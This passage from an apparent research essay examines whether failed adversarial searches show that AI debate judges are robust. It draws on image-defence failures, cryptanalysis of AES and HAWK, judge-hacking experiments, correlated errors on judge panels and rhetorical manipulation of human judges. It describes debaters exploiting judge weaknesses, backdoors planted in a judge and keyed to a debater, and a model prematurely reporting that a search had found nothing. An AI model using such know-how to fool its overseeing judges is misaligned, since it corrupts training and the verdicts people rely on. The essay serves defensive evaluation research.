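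Even a small certificate covers more changes than a search could test. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ways to change exactly three words in a 100-word argument. A certificate for three changes covers them all, but a debater can avoid it by writing a different argument. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such proofs usually hold only for specific examples. They also guarantee only that the verdict stays the same, so if the judge misreads the original transcript and reaches the wrong verdict, the certificate guarantees that wrong verdict.

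Developers could instead train a judge so that small changes to its input never have large effects on its output. Agarwal and colleagues argue against this for language models because it restricts the selective attention that makes them capable, and the resulting robustness guarantees are too weak to justify the lost capability. For now, developers who want evidence about the whole range of arguments a debater might write have to rely mainly on searches.

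### Image defences that passed their authors' tests

Research on image classifiers has produced the longest record of what happens after adversarial searches fail. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier misclassify it. Researchers have proposed many defences against such changes, usually reporting that the attacks they tried had failed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. The standard search follows the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the errors the search was meant to find. With attacks adapted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues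 defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

These defences had all been reported as robust, so the study gives a rough estimate that such reports were wrong seven times in nine (78%, 95% interval 40% to 97%). A tester could overestimate a model judge's robustness in a similar way. If the judge gives only a one-word verdict, an RL attacker gets no reward for coming close and may learn nothing, even if a slightly better argument would succeed.

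Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is faulty. Two of these are that random sampling finds errors the guided search misses, and that the attack fails even with no limit on how far it may change the image. Testers could apply similar checks to searches against a judge. If best-of-N finds an attack that RL with a comparable budget misses, something may be wrong with the RL search. And if an attacker that is allowed to rewrite the judge's instructions still can't change the verdict, the tester should look for faults in the attacker before concluding that the judge is robust.

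Searches kept missing attacks even after testing improved. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to design attacks for the particular defence, assume that the attacker knows how it works, and try new attacks on deliberately broken models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined thirteen recent defences. Almost all the researchers who proposed them had tried adaptive attacks, compared with about a third of those proposing defences in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen using only known techniques. Many of the original researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they weren't a random sample, but the paper reports the result for every defence chosen.

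In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but their attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Some null results have lasted. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, withstood Athalye and colleagues' tests in 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. The claim that held up in 2018 was modest, since the best-known version classified only 47% of a standard set of small images correctly under attack.

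The 78% figure for these classifiers is a poor estimate for debate judges. Attackers can follow gradients much more easily through pixels than through words, and image classifiers have no opponent to point out the altered pixels. The classifiers' record is still a reason to give little weight to a failed search that nobody adapted to the judge.

### What cryptographers infer from failed attacks

Cryptographers accept a long record of failed attacks as evidence that a cipher is secure. Nobody has proved that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher adopted in 2001, is secure, but people trust it because its design is public and researchers have tried to break it for a quarter of a century. Researchers also attack weakened versions, which helps show how close they are to breaking the real one. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in 10 rounds. In 2026, researchers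 at Anthropic used the model Claude Mythos Preview to speed up the best attacks of their type on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attacks are still completely impractical and don't affect the full cipher.

Failed attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, turned out to be much weaker evidence. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, it reduced the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers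 then withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

The review hadn't been careless. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but after two years of failed attempts, nobody had settled whether such a symmetry could be found in HAWK. A new kind of searcher settled it in days. An earlier US government effort to choose quantum-resistant standards had produced similar surprises. For example, a laptop could break one of the candidates, SIKE, in an hour.

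The work on AES also produced a misleading null result. In the first runs, Claude reported that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its search and began to make progress on a 6-round version. The improvement on 7 rounds came after further prompting and several days of work. Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have reported a failed search by a very capable model. On HAWK, one AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked. A tester should therefore check what the attacking model tried, as well as how many transcripts it produced.

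Model judges have had far less scrutiny than AES. A cipher's designers can also exponentially increase the computation that many attacks require by lengthening the key, but no one knows of a comparable way to make a judge more resistant to bad arguments.

### If nobody can find the attack

A developer might reply that an attack nobody can find does no harm. The full argument would be:

1. The tester's search found no attack on the judge.
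2. Debaters won't find any attack that the tester's search missed.
3. An attack that no debater finds can't affect training or verdicts.
4. So any attacks that remain are harmless.

Security researchers reason similarly. Nasr and colleagues note that the field considers a defence robust if the strongest attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. Cryptographers define security against every attacker with limited computation, not against every input. A judge that misjudges one argument in 10²⁰ would fail the strictest debate guarantees, but debaters could train against it for years without finding that argument.

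Premise 3 is true as long as "finds" includes producing the argument by accident. Premise 2 is doubtful because it requires the tester to search at least as well as the debaters, with equal access, compute and knowledge of the judge.

Compute matters most for weaknesses that are hard but feasible to find. If nothing guides the search, a search with ten times as many attempts is about ten times as likely to find a very rare attack. If RL can learn from the weakness's structure, a longer run may help far more. Many developers may also use the same judge. If 20 independent training runs each have a 5% chance of finding an attack that the tester missed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A judge is not protected if finding an attack takes only a few more days of computing than the tester used. Nasr and colleagues distinguish problems beyond the reach of current technology from those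 that a cluster of processors could solve in a day.

The tester also needs at least as much access to the judge as a debater will have. A tester who sees only majority verdicts has less information than a debater whose reward depends on every vote. The tester can avoid this problem by searching with more access than any debater will have, including access to the judge's weights. As Carlini and colleagues explain, a model that withstands attackers with full access also withstands those with less, but the reverse isn't true. The extra access helps only if the search uses it well, and the searches that failed because they relied on useless gradients did not.

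Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle, so they reject protection that depends on keeping the judge's details secret from the debaters. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it through queries. A judge's weakness meets neither condition, because replacing it would mean training a new judge, and debaters receive information about the judge with every reward. A debater that shares the judge's training data or is a copy of the same model may also have more information about the judge than the tester's attacker has.

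The difficulty of searching gives no protection if someone planted the weakness and passed the key to a debater, because that debater doesn't have to search. A supplier, an employee or an AI system that helped to train the judge could do this. Checking how the judge was made would then be more useful than searching for longer, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that adding noise to the input can neutralise such a backdoor, but only if the noise is large compared with the changes that activate it. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect could design a backdoor that survives it.

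### Why null results weaken over time

When all these conditions hold, a failed search can justify training debaters of about the same strength as the attacker, but not much stronger ones. Suppose a tester starts with these probabilities:

| State of the judge | Before the search | After today's search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness that today's search would find | 60% | 0% |
| Weakness that only next year's search would find | 20% | 50% |
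| Weakness that no feasible search would find | 10% | 25% |
| No weakness | 10% | 25% |

After the failed search, the judge still has a 75% chance of being vulnerable, but a debater no better than today's attacker won't find a weakness. Next year's debater has a 50% chance of finding one. The old result remains equally good evidence that the judge has no easy weakness, but that is not enough against the stronger debater. If next year's search also fails, the judge has a 50% chance of having a weakness that no feasible search would find. The developer's reply then succeeds, provided nobody holds a key.

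The probabilities are invented, but searchers have improved quickly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks on image defences couldn't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could break such defences on their own. Anthropic says language models went from being unable to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed within a year.

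A search can also miss an attack that only combines existing ones. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that standard attacks had little effect on PAI-Judge, a commercial model judge from Alibaba. But *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that combining two kinds of attack raised PAI-Judge's average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

Certificates don't weaken in this way, because they already cover every attacker who stays within the stated set. A developer who has only a failed search can repeat it whenever a stronger model becomes available, and should do so before training any debater more capable than the last attacker.

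## Whether the result carries over to other judges and to people

Repeating the search keeps the result up to date as debaters improve. But a developer may also change the judge, by switching to a newer model or adding others to form a panel, and often the tested model was only a stand-in for people. To apply the old result to the judge that matters, the target, the developer needs a further argument:

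1. The search found no attack on the tested judge.
2. Any attack that works on the target would also work on the tested judge.
3. So the target probably has no weakness that this search would have found.

Premise 2, the inclusion condition, requires the target's weaknesses to lie within those of the tested judge. Some overlap isn't enough, and it matters which judge's weaknesses the overlap is measured against. If 100 attacks work on a model, 10 work on people, and 8 work on both, then 80% of the attacks on people also work on the model, so a search against the model could find most of them. But only 8% of the attacks on the model work on people. How well a failed search against the model carries over to people depends on the 80% figure, whereas transfer experiments usually measure the 8%, because they take attacks found on one judge and try them on another.

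In practice the condition may hold only partly. If i is the probability that the tested judge shares a given weakness of the target, a search with detection power d against the tested judge has a power of i × d against the target. The earlier formula for the posterior applies with i × d in place of d. This assumes that the tested judge is equally likely to have weaknesses the target lacks whether or not the target is vulnerable. With a prior of 0.9 and a d of 0.95, the probability that the target is vulnerable after a failed search is 0.31 if i is 1, 0.57 if i is 0.9 and 0.83 if i is 0.5.

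A successful search is easier to apply to people because it produces an attack that can be tested on them directly. A failed search leaves the tester with nothing to try, so its value as evidence about people depends entirely on whether the result carries over from the model.

### Newer and larger models

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against eight frozen judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and each judge said whether the answer was right, without reasoning first. If a judge accepts a fraction F₀ of wrong answers before training and F afterwards, Wang measures how badly training fooled it by

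(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Against the smaller of the two models, the three judges from the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 in order of increasing size. In all three families that Wang compared, the larger judge did better. But judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 and OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85, against 0.37 for Qwen2.5 7B.

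A higher or lower score doesn't show whether two judges have the same weaknesses. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and showed them to Llama 3.2 3B. On the same scale, those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18, meaning they fooled Llama either slightly more often than ordinary wrong answers or less often. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although the marking program had marked some correct answers as wrong. A tester who had searched only Llama could therefore have missed what fools the smallest Qwen judge. In Zhou's results with similar problems, however, the trained model's wrong answers fooled every judge more often, including those from other companies. Because these results differ so much, a tester can't assume a value of i for a new pair of models.

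An upgrade can also create weaknesses. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, told small judges to adopt personas, such as a strict or a lenient grader, and measured the effect on their accuracy. When Phi-4-mini had to answer within ten tokens, no persona lowered its accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points. When it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens, the strict persona lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning had exposed the weakness. A persona is an instruction to the judge, not a debater's argument, but an argument might have a similar effect.

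A tester can replay the old transcripts to a new judge with little effort, but a new search is a better test because the attacker optimised those transcripts against the old judge.

### Panels

If three judges read the same transcript and decide by majority vote without talking, searching any two of them guarantees the inclusion condition. An argument that beats the panel has to fool at least two judges, so it must fool at least one of the two searched. A tester who has searched both thoroughly has therefore also covered the panel. Searching one member isn't enough, because an argument might fool the other two. A failed search against the whole panel also doesn't show that each member is robust, because it can miss an argument that fools one member but loses the vote.

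This guarantee assumes that each judge's verdict on a transcript is stable and that the judges don't discuss it. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges started with a true background belief. Those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so discussion turned some correct majorities into wrong verdicts.

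How much harder a panel is to beat than one judge depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the panel's vote, which here means the share of members who err, as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 1, the variance stays at ε(1 − ε) however many judges are added. For values in between, the correction used for repeated audits shows that a panel of K judges is equivalent to about K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

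Laddha and colleagues formed ten panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If the three members had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues infer from such results that the judges share most of their mistakes, but they didn't measure the correlation. Some of the shared mistakes may be faults in the automatic marking. On one set of questions, HellaSwag, the strongest judges all scored between 79% and 80%, even though they could see the reference answers.

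Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did measure it. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

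Other estimates are similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel was still more accurate than any single member. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

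These figures describe ordinary items, but an attacker can look for cases like Kohli's 51, on which every judge fails, as Zhou's training did when it produced answers that satisfied three judges at once. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on Kohli's 51 items, so models can evidently share errors that most people don't make.

### Manipulations that moved both models and people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges of AI debates. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a particular bias, such as returning repeatedly to a fact from its opening, committing logical fallacies, using needless jargon, or arguing at greater length. That side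 accused the culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, which separates the effect of the style from the effect of being right. The other four debates, one per story, contained no manipulation.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a side. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed the share of people choosing a given side by about 17 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant.

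Before people saw the debates, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge them. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. If a debate failed this test, they generated a new version.

The result supports using models to find candidates, because manipulations that had moved at least one model also moved people on average. It doesn't show how much the screening helped, because people never saw the rejected versions, which might have moved them just as much. The study also can't test the inclusion condition, because the screening removed every manipulation that might have worked on people but on none of the models. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare the human and model verdicts but left this out of their analysis.

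The screening depended heavily on the choice of model. A manipulation can change a model's verdict only if the model favoured the other side in the ordinary debate, so each model had 32 chances to change. In the published verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 24 times, GPT-5.4 23 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only four times. If Liu and colleagues had screened with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone, they would have kept four of the 64 manipulations. Even if those four had persuaded every reader, they would explain an average shift of only about six points, so some of the other 60 probably swayed people too. The lower end of the interval leaves this uncertain, and each model judged each debate only once. Still, a model that is harder to sway may be less useful for predicting which manipulations sway people, even if it is a better judge.

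Factors other than the arguments, such as speaking order, may influence human judges. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so the difference could have arisen because two of the stories were easier. If speaking order does matter, a search that changes only the wording of arguments would not reveal its effect.

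### What average accuracy can show

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates from the same collection, which covered little-known scientific and technological developments. The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of their five conditions, in which each person read one debate and answered its question. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 of the 507 participants. In another condition, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

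When the models were given no background belief to adopt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance.

If similar debates correct one judge and mislead another, the two judges are probably responding to different features of the arguments. That is evidence that they have different weaknesses. It isn't conclusive, because people started with much lower accuracy than the models and had more room to improve.

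The averages do limit how many ordinary errors two judges can share. After the debates, people were wrong 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 was wrong 9.6% of the time. Even if every person who read a debate that GPT-5.2 misjudged was also wrong, those cases would make up at most

9.6 / 42.4 ≈ 23%

of the human errors, assuming that people and the model judged a comparable mix of debates. On at least three quarters of the occasions when a person was wrong, GPT-5.2 would have been right. The more accurate a model judge is, the fewer human errors it can share.

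This limit doesn't apply to attacks, because nobody had optimised the arguments against the people or the models. Many of the participants were probably wrong because the subject was unfamiliar. A judge that errs on 40% of ordinary debates because of unfamiliarity could still have a lower worst-case error than one that errs on 10%.

Similar average accuracy is even less informative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions. They were right 70.1% of the time, and a model judge was right 69.8% of the time. Each was wrong on about 30% of claims, so their errors could overlap almost completely or not at all. Rahman and colleagues also gave models personas based on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, which is further from the human average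 than the judge without a persona.

### Measuring inclusion

To estimate i for people, researchers would have to begin with attacks on people and then try them on the model:

1. Choose questions with known answers that people usually decide correctly after an ordinary debate.
2. Search for arguments that mislead people, using only human verdicts as feedback.
3. Confirm each attack on new readers, comparing it with an ordinary debate on the same question.
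4. Show the confirmed attacks to the model judge, and count how many also make it give a wrong verdict that it doesn't give after the ordinary debate.

If the researchers confirmed 60 attacks on people and 45 of them also worked on the model, the estimate of i would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 85%. With the same prior of 0.9 and detection power of 0.95, the probability that people are vulnerable would still be 0.72 after a failed search against the model.

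Human feedback is the expensive part. Researchers would need about 40 readers for the attack and 40 for the ordinary debate to reliably detect that an argument raises the error rate from 20% to 50%. Liu and colleagues planned for only five readers per manipulated debate, enough to estimate an average effect but not to confirm individual attacks. At the $4.50 they paid each participant, confirming one attack would cost about $360 and confirming 60 about $21,600, plus the cost of testing candidates that turned out not to work.

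Researchers could save money by having models screen the candidates, but this would defeat the purpose by removing the attacks that work only on people. The estimate also depends on how the attacks were found. If people wrote them all, it might be lower or higher than it would be for arguments that a trained debater would find. It also describes only the attacks that researchers managed to collect, which may be the easiest to find.

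The same data would help a tester choose which model to attack. A weak judge may share more human weaknesses, but a search against it will seldom fail. A search against a strong judge will fail more often, but each failure may be weaker evidence about people. The tester can also search against several models and measure what share of the attacks that work on people also work on at least one of the models. That share can't be lower than the share for any single model, and a failure against all of them would be better evidence about people.
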